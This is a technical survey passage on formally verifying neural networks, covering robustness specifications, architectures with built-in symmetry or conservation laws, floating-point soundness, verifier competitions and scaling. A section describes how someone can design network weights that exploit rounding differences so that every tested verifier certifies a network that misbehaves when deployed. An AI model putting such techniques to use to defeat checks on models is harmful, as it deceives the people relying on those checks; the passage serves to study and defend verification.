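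Forty evaluators each classified 100 pictures of digits, half of them unaltered. The evaluators all agreed on the labels of 98 of 100 unaltered test pictures. The table shows how often at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label for an altered picture. Pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Largest change per pixel | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
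| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a published network whose developers had proved it robust to changes of up to 0.4 on 87% of the MNIST test set. On the 100 pictures made by the program, the network gave the original label to 96% but matched the human label on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). It matched the human label on 12% of the pictures made by hand. A classifier that always gave the original label would match people at the same rates, since people had switched labels on 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of those made by hand.

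The proof is correct. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so a change of 0.4 can raise a black pixel to 0.4 or lower a white one to 0.6. A network can be robust to changes this large by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1, which recovers the original digit. But a person may read the new grey strokes as part of the digit.

### Smaller and better-shaped input sets

The obvious reply is that a limit of 0.4 was too large. Each picture has a smallest change that makes people choose another class. If the limit is below the size of that change, every picture in the box should keep its label, and the conflict disappears. Tramèr and colleagues agree that this is true by definition.

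The reply works reasonably well for current proofs on colour pictures. The competition's benchmark of specially trained CIFAR-10 networks allows changes of 2/255 or 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite cases in which altered CIFAR-10 pictures misled people or came to look like another class, but these needed changes of 25/255 or 32/255. On larger photographs, a change of 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. However, no one can compute the safe limit for a given picture, and a single limit for a whole collection has to be low enough for the picture whose apparent class is easiest to change.

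A small box also leaves out many harmless changes. For example, shifting a digit by one pixel changes some pixels completely, but people still read the same digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that no easily built measure of distance solves this in general. If a distance always placed two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes, one example of each class would be enough to classify every picture by its nearest example. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, the same difficulty as in the stop-sign example.

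This result doesn't rule out useful input sets, because a specification only needs a set in which every picture has the required label, not a perfect distance. The set can leave out most pictures of that class.

Tramèr and colleagues' second objection concerns training rather than proof. They found that networks trained to resist changes of 0.1 or 0.2 already agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Those digits lie outside the boxes the networks had trained on, so a proof for the smaller box would remain correct, but the training that made it possible may have made the network too insensitive elsewhere. The evidence covers only MNIST and a small number of altered pictures.

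Better-shaped input sets, such as rotations or learned fog, include large harmless changes without letting every pixel vary separately. Training on shifted and rotated digits as well as pixel noise brought networks closer to the human labels, but with large pixel changes they still did worse than an ordinary network. A better shape also doesn't guarantee the right label. Enough shear can make one digit look like another, and dense enough fog can hide a traffic sign completely. If the input set includes such pictures, the specification requires the classifier to give the original label even though a person could no longer recognize the digit or sign.

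## Building or training the property into the network

An exact symmetry or conservation law can require weights to match exactly, which ordinary training rarely achieves. Designers can avoid this problem by choosing an architecture that has the property whatever its weights are. A short proof then covers every input and every network with that architecture, including networks far too large for any verifier. However, such an architecture can represent fewer functions and often needs more computation. A less restrictive option is to train an ordinary network so that violations become rarer or easier to rule out.

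### Symmetry by construction

If every layer of a network is equivariant, the whole network is too. For a list of numbers, one such layer computes

ReLU(*axᵢ* + *b*(*x₁* + … + *xₙ*))

for each item *xᵢ*, with the same *a* and *b* throughout. Swapping two items swaps their outputs and changes nothing else, for any *a* and *b*. An ordinary layer from ten numbers to ten numbers has 100 weights, while this one has two. It needs fewer examples to train but can represent fewer functions.

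Rotations in space are harder to build in. A layer may add vectors together or rescale them according to their lengths, but it can't apply a ReLU to one coordinate, because the result would depend on the choice of axes. Networks for molecules also use features with finer angular detail, up to some order *L*, and combine them with an operation called a tensor product. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* that the computation in simple implementations grows as the sixth power of *L*, so doubling *L* multiplies it by 64.

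Designers therefore often stop at a low order and build finer outputs from products of coarse features. Abbott and colleagues found that this can fail in a gold crystal, where each atom's neighbours surround it so evenly that the coarse features almost cancel and their products carry little information. They trained an equivariant network called MACE on one structure of 64 atoms and tested it on 99 others. Outputs that depended on such products fitted the training structure, but on the others they were often no better than predicting zero. A network with all the orders it needed did generalise, but it required more computation.

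Averaging works with any network. The designer runs the network on every transformed version of the input and averages the results, so the output no longer depends on which version was supplied. For the imperfect network ReLU(*x*) + 1.01·ReLU(−*x*), averaging over *x* and −*x* gives 1.005|*x*|, which is exactly symmetric. Mirror symmetry in ACAS Xu would take two runs per decision, while covering every ordering of a ten-item list would take 3,628,800.

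Canonicalisation runs the network once, on a standard version of the input, such as a sorted list. Sorting a list of numbers is continuous, so a small change in the list makes a small change in the sorted list. For points in a plane, a natural choice is to rotate them until the first lies on the positive horizontal axis, but this is not continuous. If the points start at (0.001, 0) and (0, 1), they are already in standard position. If the first point then moves to (−0.001, 0), the points must be rotated by 180 degrees, and the second jumps to (0, −1). The network's output can jump too, so local robustness may fail there even if the original network was smooth.

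For some symmetries, every canonicalisation rule has jumps. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove this in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* for rotations of two or more points in a plane or three or more in space, and for reordering points in a plane. They instead average over a few standard versions, with each version's weight falling to zero before that version jumps. For ten distinct points in a plane, 18 weighted orderings are enough.

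### Monotone networks

If all the weights in a ReLU network are zero or positive, its output never falls when any input rises. To guarantee this for income alone in a credit-scoring network, the designer requires only the weights on the paths from the income input to be zero or positive.

The restriction excludes more than it needs to. ReLU networks with non-negative weights are always convex, meaning that their slopes can only increase. The earlier example ReLU(*x*) − 0.5·ReLU(*x* − 1) is monotone, but its slope falls from 1 to ½, so no such network can represent it. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that alternating between units that flatten out on the left and units that flatten out on the right removes this limit. The function min(*x*, 1) flattens out on the right, and on [0, 2] the example equals

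0.5*x* + 0.5·min(*x*, 1),

which has only positive weights.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, train a network without constraining its weights, then try to prove that it is monotonic. They penalise negative slopes at 1,024 random points in each training step. After training, a mixed-integer solver looks for the lowest slope anywhere in the input domain. If that slope is negative, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again.

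Checking the slope takes one copy of the network instead of two. In a network with one hidden layer, each active unit adds a fixed amount to the slope and each inactive unit adds nothing. The slope of the example is therefore *z₁* − 0.5*z₂*, where each *z* is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. Since the first unit is always active, the slope is at least ½. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues check the layers in pairs and require every pair to be monotone. This requirement is stricter than necessary, so they also train the network to meet it.

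On three classification tasks, Liu and colleagues' networks were between 0.1 and 1.6 percentage points more accurate than networks of the same size with non-negative weights. The largest gain was on a chest X-ray task, where results varied by about as much between training runs. The method is limited mainly by its solver, which took less than four seconds with 100 units in the first layer, but they consider around 1,000 switches impractical.

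### Forces from an energy

A Hamiltonian network has a single output, an energy *H(q, p)* that depends on position *q* and momentum *p*. The simulator computes the motion from its derivatives:

*q′* = ∂*H*/∂*p*, *p′* = −∂*H*/∂*q*.

The chain rule then gives the rate of change of the energy,

*H′* = (∂*H*/∂*q*)(∂*H*/∂*p*) − (∂*H*/∂*p*)(∂*H*/∂*q*) = 0,

so the motion conserves *H* for any weights.

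Many networks that simulate molecules use the same idea. They predict the potential energy of a group of atoms and compute the force on each atom as the negative derivative of that energy with respect to the atom's position. The forces then do zero total work around any closed path. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) reports that computing the derivatives makes a simulation two to three times slower. Several recent networks save this time by predicting the forces directly.

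When a network predicts forces directly, small errors can add up to a large error in energy. Suppose a spring pulls a particle towards the centre with a force equal to its distance, and the particle circles at distance 1 with a total energy of 1. If the network's predicted force has a 1% error that always points along the direction of travel, each lap adds 0.01 × 2π, or about 6%, to the particle's energy. An error of the same size pointing towards the centre would add nothing, but a test of average force error would give the same result for both.

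Bigi and colleagues trained both kinds of network on liquid water, using the same architecture. The direct network's force error was about 30% higher. In a simulation that should have conserved energy, it heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), enough to bring room-temperature water to its boiling point in roughly ten picoseconds. ORB, a general-purpose network with direct forces, heated it ten times faster, although its developers had not trained it on this data set.

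Simulators can remove excess heat with a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately held the temperature steady but slowed the water's diffusion by a factor of about five, which cancels the time saved. A thermostat that adjusts all the speeds together disturbs the motion less, but it hides a temperature imbalance between the elements. The table shows how far each element was from the 300 kelvin target.

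| Forces | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives of an energy | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| Direct | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| Direct, ORB | +36.2 | −70 |
| Direct, corrected every eighth step | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The last row shows the solution Bigi and colleagues recommend. One network predicts both kinds of force, and the simulator uses the direct forces at every step and corrects them with the energy-based ones every eighth step. This is only about 20% slower than using direct forces alone. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) extends the idea by training a small direct-force network to imitate a larger energy-based one.

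The case against predicting forces directly is strongest for long simulations. *ADAPT* (2025) uses separate networks for energy and force, and both beat leading alternatives on its benchmarks. It also did better than an energy-based network at finding stable arrangements of atoms, a task that doesn't require tracking their motion. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) points out that a designer can also constrain directly predicted forces to conserve energy.

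### Projecting onto a conservation law

For a law that is linear in the outputs, such as conservation of mass, a final layer can correct any prediction. Write the law as *Az* = *b*, where the rows of *A* are independent, and let *y* be the network's raw output. The layer should return the closest *z* that obeys the law, so it minimises

½‖*z* − *y*‖² subject to *Az* = *b*.

With one multiplier in the list λ for each constraint, the minimum satisfies *z* − *y* + *A*ᵀλ = 0, which means *z* = *y* − *A*ᵀλ. Substituting this into the law gives *Ay* − *AA*ᵀλ = *b*, so λ = (*AA*ᵀ)⁻¹(*Ay* − *b*) and

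*z* = *y* − *A*ᵀ(*AA*ᵀ)⁻¹(*Ay* − *b*).

*ENFORCE* (2025) derives the same formula and applies it repeatedly to curved constraints, replacing them with linear approximations.

Suppose three boxes hold a total mass of 10. Then *A* is the row (1, 1, 1), *AA*ᵀ is 3, and the layer subtracts a third of the excess from each box. A prediction of (2.1, 3.0, 5.2) adds up to 10.3, so the layer changes it to (2.0, 2.9, 5.1).

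If the law is right, this correction never increases the squared error. The true answer also satisfies *Az* = *b*, so the correction is at right angles to the remaining error, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared error falls by the squared length of the correction. If the true masses are (2, 3, 5), it falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The layer is linear, so an ordinary verifier can include it when checking other properties.

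But the projection can break a different law. It turns (0.05, 4.0, 6.25) into (−0.05, 3.9, 6.15), and a box can't hold a negative mass. The closest point that satisfies both requirements is (0, 3.875, 6.125), which sets the first box to zero and splits the remaining excess equally between the other two. *Pinet* (2025) provides a layer that enforces several requirements at once, as long as the permitted outputs form a convex set. *HardNet* (2024) handles linear equations and inequalities that change with the input, and includes a proof that a network using the added layer can still approximate any function that obeys them.

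Laws that contain derivatives take more computation to enforce. *DAE-HardNet* (2025) describes the exact projection for such laws as computationally demanding and replaces the functions with short Taylor expansions. Conservation of mass is easier to enforce, even in a simulation over time, because a program can project after each step. *Structure-preserving generalized transferable neural networks for the Cahn-Hilliard equation* (2026) does this for a model of how a mixture separates, and conserves the total mass on its grid exactly at every step.

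### Penalties and certified training

A penalty adds the size of any violation to the loss that training minimises. It works with any architecture and almost any property, but it only measures violations at sampled points, so it doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies the property. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) compares a penalty with a projection layer on a model with nine outputs and four linear laws. The projection layer eliminated the violations, while a penalised network of the same architecture kept violating the laws. Qin and colleagues' pendulum model, trained with an energy penalty, still gained energy near roughly a quarter of the test points.

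Checks that vary one input at a time can miss violations that remain after training. Liu and colleagues trained a network with a monotonicity penalty to predict whether people would reoffend. They varied four measures of past convictions one at a time for one person, and the predicted risk rose with each measure. But when they changed several measures together, they found a person with fewer convictions and a higher predicted risk.

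For some properties, even measuring the violation is slow. A force field conserves energy only if the matrix of derivatives of its forces with respect to atom positions is symmetric, and computing this matrix takes about three extra passes through the network per atom. Bigi and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to penalize asymmetry during training. Training on randomly rotated copies of the data, which teaches rotational symmetry with little extra computation, doesn't help either, because energy conservation is not a symmetry of the inputs.

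Certified training, which CT-BaB applied to drone controllers, lowers a proved upper bound on the violation over a whole box of inputs instead of the violation at sampled points. The difference shows up in a version of the earlier network with two cancelling units,

*h(x)* = *c*·ReLU(*x* − 1) − *c*·ReLU(*x* − 1), with *x* in [0, 2],

which must stay below 0.2. The output is always 0, so a penalty has nothing to correct, but interval bounds allow an output of up to *c*. Certified training lowers *c* until the bound drops below 0.2, which leaves the function unchanged but makes it provable.

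On a real network, the same pressure also shrinks weights that the network needs, which can reduce accuracy. The proof covers only the boxes used in training, so it holds over the whole domain only if they fill it, as they did for the drone controllers.

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, make the bound itself cheap by writing the network as the difference of two monotone networks, *f* = *g* − *k*. On an interval from *l* to *u*, each part is smallest at *l* and largest at *u*, so

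*g(l)* − *k(u)* ≤ *f(x)* ≤ *g(u)* − *k(l)*.

Computing the bounds takes two ordinary runs of the network, whatever its depth. How tight the bounds are depends on how the function is written as a difference. For example, the function 1 − |*x* − 1| has outputs between 0 and 1 on [0, 2]. Writing it as *x* − 2·ReLU(*x* − 1) gives bounds of −2 and 2, while min(*x*, 1) − ReLU(*x* − 1) gives −1 and 1. Training can therefore penalise the width of the bounds directly.

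No division of this function can give a width below 2. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width is always at least the total amount the output rises and falls, so a function that oscillates a lot gets loose bounds regardless of training. Their trained networks came within 0.5% of this limit. On deep networks, the bounds were only 5.1% wider than those from CROWN with tuned slopes and were much faster to compute. Prediction accuracy on the pendulum benchmark fell slightly, from 0.994 to 0.988 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

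### Is built-in symmetry worth the cost?

AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, is the most prominent model to drop built-in symmetry. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, found that the model didn't need the equivariant processing of positions used in AlphaFold 2, and left it out to keep the design simple. They trained the model on randomly rotated and shifted structures instead. They also dropped the penalties that kept AlphaFold 2's chemical bonds plausible. They run the model several times from different random starting points to get the handedness of molecules right.

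AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessors, but so much else had changed that the comparison doesn't measure the effect of dropping built-in symmetry. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several other models that dropped it, including Zatom-1, which generates molecules and materials. However, an appendix to *Zatom-1* (2026) reports that a rotation-equivariant counterpart, tested on molecules, learned faster and scored higher.

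Controlled comparisons of equivariant and ordinary networks agree most about the role of training data. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), a study of turbulence models, finds equivariance most useful for small networks with little data. In *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026), training on rotated copies of the data improved ordinary networks, but equivariant ones still performed better. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), which tested predictions of the motion of colliding objects, finds that ordinary networks trained on rotated copies could match equivariant ones with enough passes through the data.

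Researchers disagree more about computation. In Brehmer and colleagues' tests, the equivariant network was better by a similar factor at every compute budget across a thousandfold range. But they measured budgets in theoretical operations, and two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, so such an advantage may disappear on real hardware.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, make the strongest case for building symmetry into the network. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and found that the prediction error fell as a power of the computation used. The exponent differed between types, so the gap between them widens as computation increases.

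| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent | Extra computation to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Learned from data | 0.142 | 132 times |
| MC-EGNN | Built in, with arrows | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, with distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Built in, with finer angular features | 0.403 | 6 times |

The ranking was the same for training time. Adding a symmetry penalty required six times as much computation and did not change the exponent. However, the networks differed in more than symmetry. The one without symmetry was not a transformer, the type of network used in AlphaFold 3, because transformers were unstable in these tests. Each network also had to fit on a single GPU.

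Abbott and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion for properties such as how a molecule responds to a magnetic field. PET, the transformer without built-in rotation, matched or beat published reference models while running faster, and it needed less memory than the equivariant ones. These properties need fine angular detail, which is where equivariant layers need the most computation. Because the reference models were existing releases, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry either. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) review both approaches in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* and note that the two often reach comparable accuracy.

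If accuracy is the only aim, the choice between building symmetry in and training on rotated copies therefore depends on the task and the hardware. Needing a guarantee is a further reason to build it in, because a network that learned the symmetry from rotated copies can still violate it on an untested input.

### What design cannot guarantee

A law built into a network may not hold for the system being modeled. A Hamiltonian network can't represent a pendulum slowed by friction, because the network keeps energy constant. If one of the three boxes has a leak, the projection layer adds the missing mass back and makes an accurate prediction worse. Gravity pulls falling objects in a particular direction, so Brehmer and colleagues had to supply that direction as an input that rotates with the scene.

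A prediction can also obey the right law and still be inaccurate. Predicting (10, 0, 0), with all the mass in the first box, conserves the total even if the mass is actually spread across the boxes. A network that predicts the same energy for every arrangement of atoms is exactly rotationally symmetric and conserves energy, but it predicts zero force on every atom.

A law that holds for continuous motion can also fail once a computer divides the motion into steps. Take a mass on a spring with energy ½(*q*² + *p*²) and exactly correct forces. The simplest method moves from one step to the next by

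*q⁺* = *q* + *hp*, *p⁺* = *p* − *hq*,

where *h* is the length of the step. Squaring and adding shows that the energy grows by a factor of 1 + *h*² each time. With *h* = 0.1, it is 2.7 times too high after 100 steps.

Using the new momentum *p⁺* instead of *p* in the first equation almost solves the problem. The simulation then conserves *q*² + *p*² − *hqp* exactly, so the energy varies but stays within 11% of its starting value. Molecular simulators use a related method that also keeps a quantity close to the energy nearly constant. This depends on the forces being derived from an energy, which is another reason predicting forces directly causes problems.

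Even with a suitable method, energy drift depends on how well the network is trained. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) reports that the energy of a fully trained silicon model drifted by thousandths of a millielectronvolt per atom per picosecond. An undertrained model with the same architecture drifted more than a hundred times faster.

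## How far a proof can be trusted, and how large a network it can cover

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but the program that runs the network rounds to a limited number of digits after almost every operation. Verifiers are programs too, so they also round, and they can contain bugs. A mathematically valid argument can therefore lead to a false claim about the program that runs the network.

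### Why the order of addition matters

Take a network that adds up its three inputs. Over the real numbers, reordering the inputs never changes the sum, and a verifier can prove this easily. In double precision, a common format that keeps about 16 digits,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

Because of rounding, a program that adds from left to right gets a slightly larger sum for the list (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) than for (0.2, 0.3, 0.1). A lender that approves only applications with a sum above 0.6 would therefore approve the first list and reject the second. Swapping the first two items never changes the sum, because *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* round to the same number, but the other generator of all reorderings, the cycle that moves the first item to the end, can change it.

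A small tolerance covers errors like this one, but rounding errors can also be large. Double precision rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³, so evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use this example in *No Soundness in the Real World* to explain why careful rounding inside the verifier is not enough. A verifier that uses the second order and rounds its bounds outwards gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for the exact sum, but a deployed program that uses the first order outputs 0, outside that interval.

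Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact value, and practically sound if they contain every value the deployed program can produce. Practical soundness is harder because a GPU splits a sum among many processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The same input can then give several outputs, all of which a proof has to cover. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because it only describes the exact function more accurately.

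An attacker can exploit the difference between exact and machine arithmetic. Suppose a hidden unit computes *u* = 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, and the network adds 1000(1 − *u*) to the score of one class. In exact arithmetic *u* is 1, so the score doesn't change. On a machine that computes *u* as 0, the score rises by 1000 and that class wins for almost every input. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

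Earlier attacks exploited other numerical errors. Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed a network that caused rounding errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, constructed images that violate a verified guarantee. They also showed that someone who can choose the weights can make CROWN give wrong results. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions.

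The danger depends on where the network comes from. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the carefully balanced huge numbers these attacks need, so engineers who trained a network themselves can mostly protect a proof by requiring the property to hold by a margin larger than the accumulated rounding error. A margin does not protect against a supplier who designed the weights to deceive, because the hidden unit described above can add any amount to a score.

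Jia and Rinard suggest either modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed program or using networks that compute with low-precision integers. Adding integers gives the same total in any order unless the total is too large to store. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a specification state the number type, but the type alone doesn't determine the order of additions. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses rounding in the deployed network.

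### Testing the verifiers

Two tools that disagree can't both be right, but two that agree may both be wrong. The best test is therefore a problem with a known answer. SoundnessBench contains 60 problems, some with counterexamples that its makers hid from gradient search. In the 2026 competition the results were:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
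| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The counterexamples were hidden well enough that SuperSimple, which refutes properties only by gradient search, found none of them. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, solved the most problems but came second to Vibecheck because of its single penalty. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers together with missing counterexamples, so a penalty doesn't necessarily mean that a tool claimed a false proof. Another entrant, Agate, received 955 penalties, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

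Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, generate problems whose answers follow from how the networks are built. Their collection is called VeriStress-GT. One of their constructions begins with a layer like

5 + ReLU(−*x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1),

which equals 5 for every *x* between 0 and 1. Whatever network follows receives the same number for every permitted input, so its answer cannot change, however large it is. Another construction adds up differences such as ReLU(*s* + 2) − ReLU(*s* + 1). These are never negative, but a relaxation that treats the two units separately doesn't record this.

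Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 such problems, all with true properties, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN proved 193, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum 105. Many of the gaps arose because a tool did not support the type of network, for example one with attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input.

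Several verifiers also reported counterexamples to true properties. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. For one set of problems, they used a mixed-integer solver to compute the exact distance at which a network's answer first changes, then set the radius of the input set to 99.9% of that distance. This was close enough to cause false counterexamples. The labels in this set are less certain than the others because mixed-integer solvers also have numerical tolerances.

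A separate test with false properties exposed a more serious error in one popular verifier. It mishandled conditions joined by "or" and reported false properties as proved. Such conditions are common, since a counterexample to local robustness is an input for which the network scores at least one other class above the expected one. The developers have since fixed the bug.

In the competition, a good guess can earn the same credit as a proof. SobolBox, another entrant, evaluates a network at many points, searches for its extreme outputs, and answers "proved" if none of them breaks the condition. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. The organisers still credited it with 204 proofs, including all 59 on the LinearizeNN benchmark, and penalised it only twice. On the image-generator benchmark, it got credit for nine proofs, one more than the best verifiers.

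### When "proved" and "refuted" are both accepted

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a genuine counterexample near the limit can fail this check because a verifier on a GPU and the competition organisers' reference program may compute slightly different outputs. Earlier competitions therefore allowed small violations of the constraints. This effectively changes the property being checked, which can be true as written but false once the constraints are looser.

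In the first worked example, the property *f(x)* ≤ 1 on [0, 2] is true, and the output is exactly 1 for every *x* from 1 to 2. A counterexample needs an output above 1, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input 1.5 counts as one because its output of 1 falls short by less than the tolerance. One tool can then earn points for proving the property and another for refuting it.

In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs, so a counterexample must lie exactly within the input set. They run the network on it in a fixed version of a standard program and compare the output with the condition:

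- If the output breaks the condition exactly, the property counts as false, and tools that claimed a proof lose points.
- If it does so only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool earns full points, but tools that claimed a proof keep theirs.

Both verdicts can therefore still stand, as they did on at least one cruise-control query. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. It makes the results reproducible, but the reference program also rounds, so the result in an extremely close case can depend on which program runs the network.

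The tolerance is a particular problem for relational properties. If a monotonicity query allows the two inputs to be equal, any such pair gives equal outputs, which are exactly on the boundary of a strict violation. With the tolerance, the pair counts as a counterexample for any network, even a perfectly monotone one. The published totals for the monotonic ACAS Xu benchmark don't separate exact counterexamples from tolerated ones, so some of the 50 may be of this kind. A fixed tolerance also ignores scale. The residual that Mukherjee and colleagues certified for the wave equation, 0.00007, is smaller than the tolerance.

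### Proofs that another program can check

A verification tool must produce any counterexample it reports, but it can report a proof by answering only "unsat". A proof certificate would record enough of the argument behind that answer for a simpler program to check it.

For the first worked example, the certificate would list the two cases on either side of *x* = 1. On the left, combining *f(x)* = *x* with *x* ≤ 1 gives *f(x)* ≤ 1, which contradicts *f(x)* > 1. The case on the right ends in a similar contradiction. In general, each case is a list of linear constraints with no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of these constraints gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1, and the certificate stores the weights. To check each case, the checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions. It also has to confirm that the cases cover the whole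 input set.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou. Marabou's original checker was an ordinary program with rounding errors, so Desmartin and colleagues later rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved it correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) instead proves the certifying program correct. That program computes a Lipschitz bound for the network and checks whether the top class's lead on a given input is large enough to certify robustness. This approach works well for a short program but would be much harder to apply to a large, fast-changing tool like α,β-CROWN.

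The competition did not require certificates in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal. Roy and colleagues point out that the old specification format hindered certificates because it lacked an exact meaning, and a checker has to know precisely which statement the proof is about. Size is also an obstacle, because a certificate needs an entry for every case, and the lidar drone's controller needed about 20 million. For curved functions such as sines, the checker also needs proven bounds on each function.

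A checked certificate would settle disputes such as the one over the vision transformers, where ACT reported far more proofs than α,β-CROWN. It would not show that the specification is right, and it would cover the deployed program's rounding only if the proof accounts for it.

### Network size and input size

The competition's largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications in 2026. The networks with physical or relational specifications are mostly much smaller:

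| Benchmark | Subject | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone | 275 | 6 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu, two runs | Monotonicity, agreement | 13,000 per network | Up to 10 |
| ml4acopf | Power grids | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 |
| LinearizeNN | Taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 |
| MetaRoom | Camera motion | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 |
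| cGAN | Generated images | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 | Local robustness | 138 million | 1–150,528 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. PyRAT proved 15 specifications for VGG-16 but none for the drone, whose network is 500,000 times smaller. Each VGG-16 specification covers changes to a single photograph. Some allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most ReLUs fixed as either active or inactive. The drone's specifications cover large sets of drone states, over which many units can switch between active and inactive.

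Network size matters when the task stays the same. Konstantin Kaulen trained two image classifiers for local robustness, with the same number of layers but different widths. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 658 of 10,000 images for the narrower network and 1,433 for the wider one.

Memory is also a limit, since most tools need the network and all its bounds to fit on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tried two ways of dividing this work between two GPUs. Splitting both the weights and the calculation halved peak memory, but each GPU had to use simple intervals for some layers, and on a six-layer network the resulting bounds were off by more than 700. Splitting only weight storage left the bounds identical to the last digit and cut peak memory by 34–39% on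 wide networks.

Dividing the weights no longer saved memory once the verifier used branch and bound, because it then tunes a separate slope for every undecided ReLU, in every case it examines, for every output it bounds. For one digit classifier, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes.

### Language models

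The largest language models with published weights have about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Research on verifying language models uses far smaller ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether the model's most likely next word (or piece of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it certifies 20 of 50 samples.

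These certificates are not proofs in the usual sense, because they rely on an estimated error multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples, but tests showed that some results were unsound. The researchers raised the factor to 2 and then found no errors in 450 tests, though this doesn't guarantee that the certificates are correct for every input. The property is also very limited, because a small change in the numbers that represent the text usually doesn't match any change a user could make to the wording.

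Other researchers are adapting zonotopes, the sets that PyRAT and CORA use, to language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA and gives up completeness to scale better. Duong, Le and Nguyen's *ZonoGPT* (2026) works towards a relaxation suited to large GPT models. Even a very tight relaxation would not settle what to prove about these models, because nobody has a formula for a truthful or harmless answer.

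### Properties that no algorithm can decide

Verifying a ReLU network against a linear specification is NP-complete, so a complete verifier always finishes, but it may take impractically long. Problems with more general networks or specifications can be harder in principle.

Isac and colleagues (2023) proved that deciding exact properties of networks with certain smooth units, such as sigmoids, is equivalent to a problem Alfred Tarski posed about arithmetic with exponentials, and nobody knows whether any algorithm can solve it. Verifiers still prove many properties of such networks, because approximate bounds are enough when a property holds with some margin.

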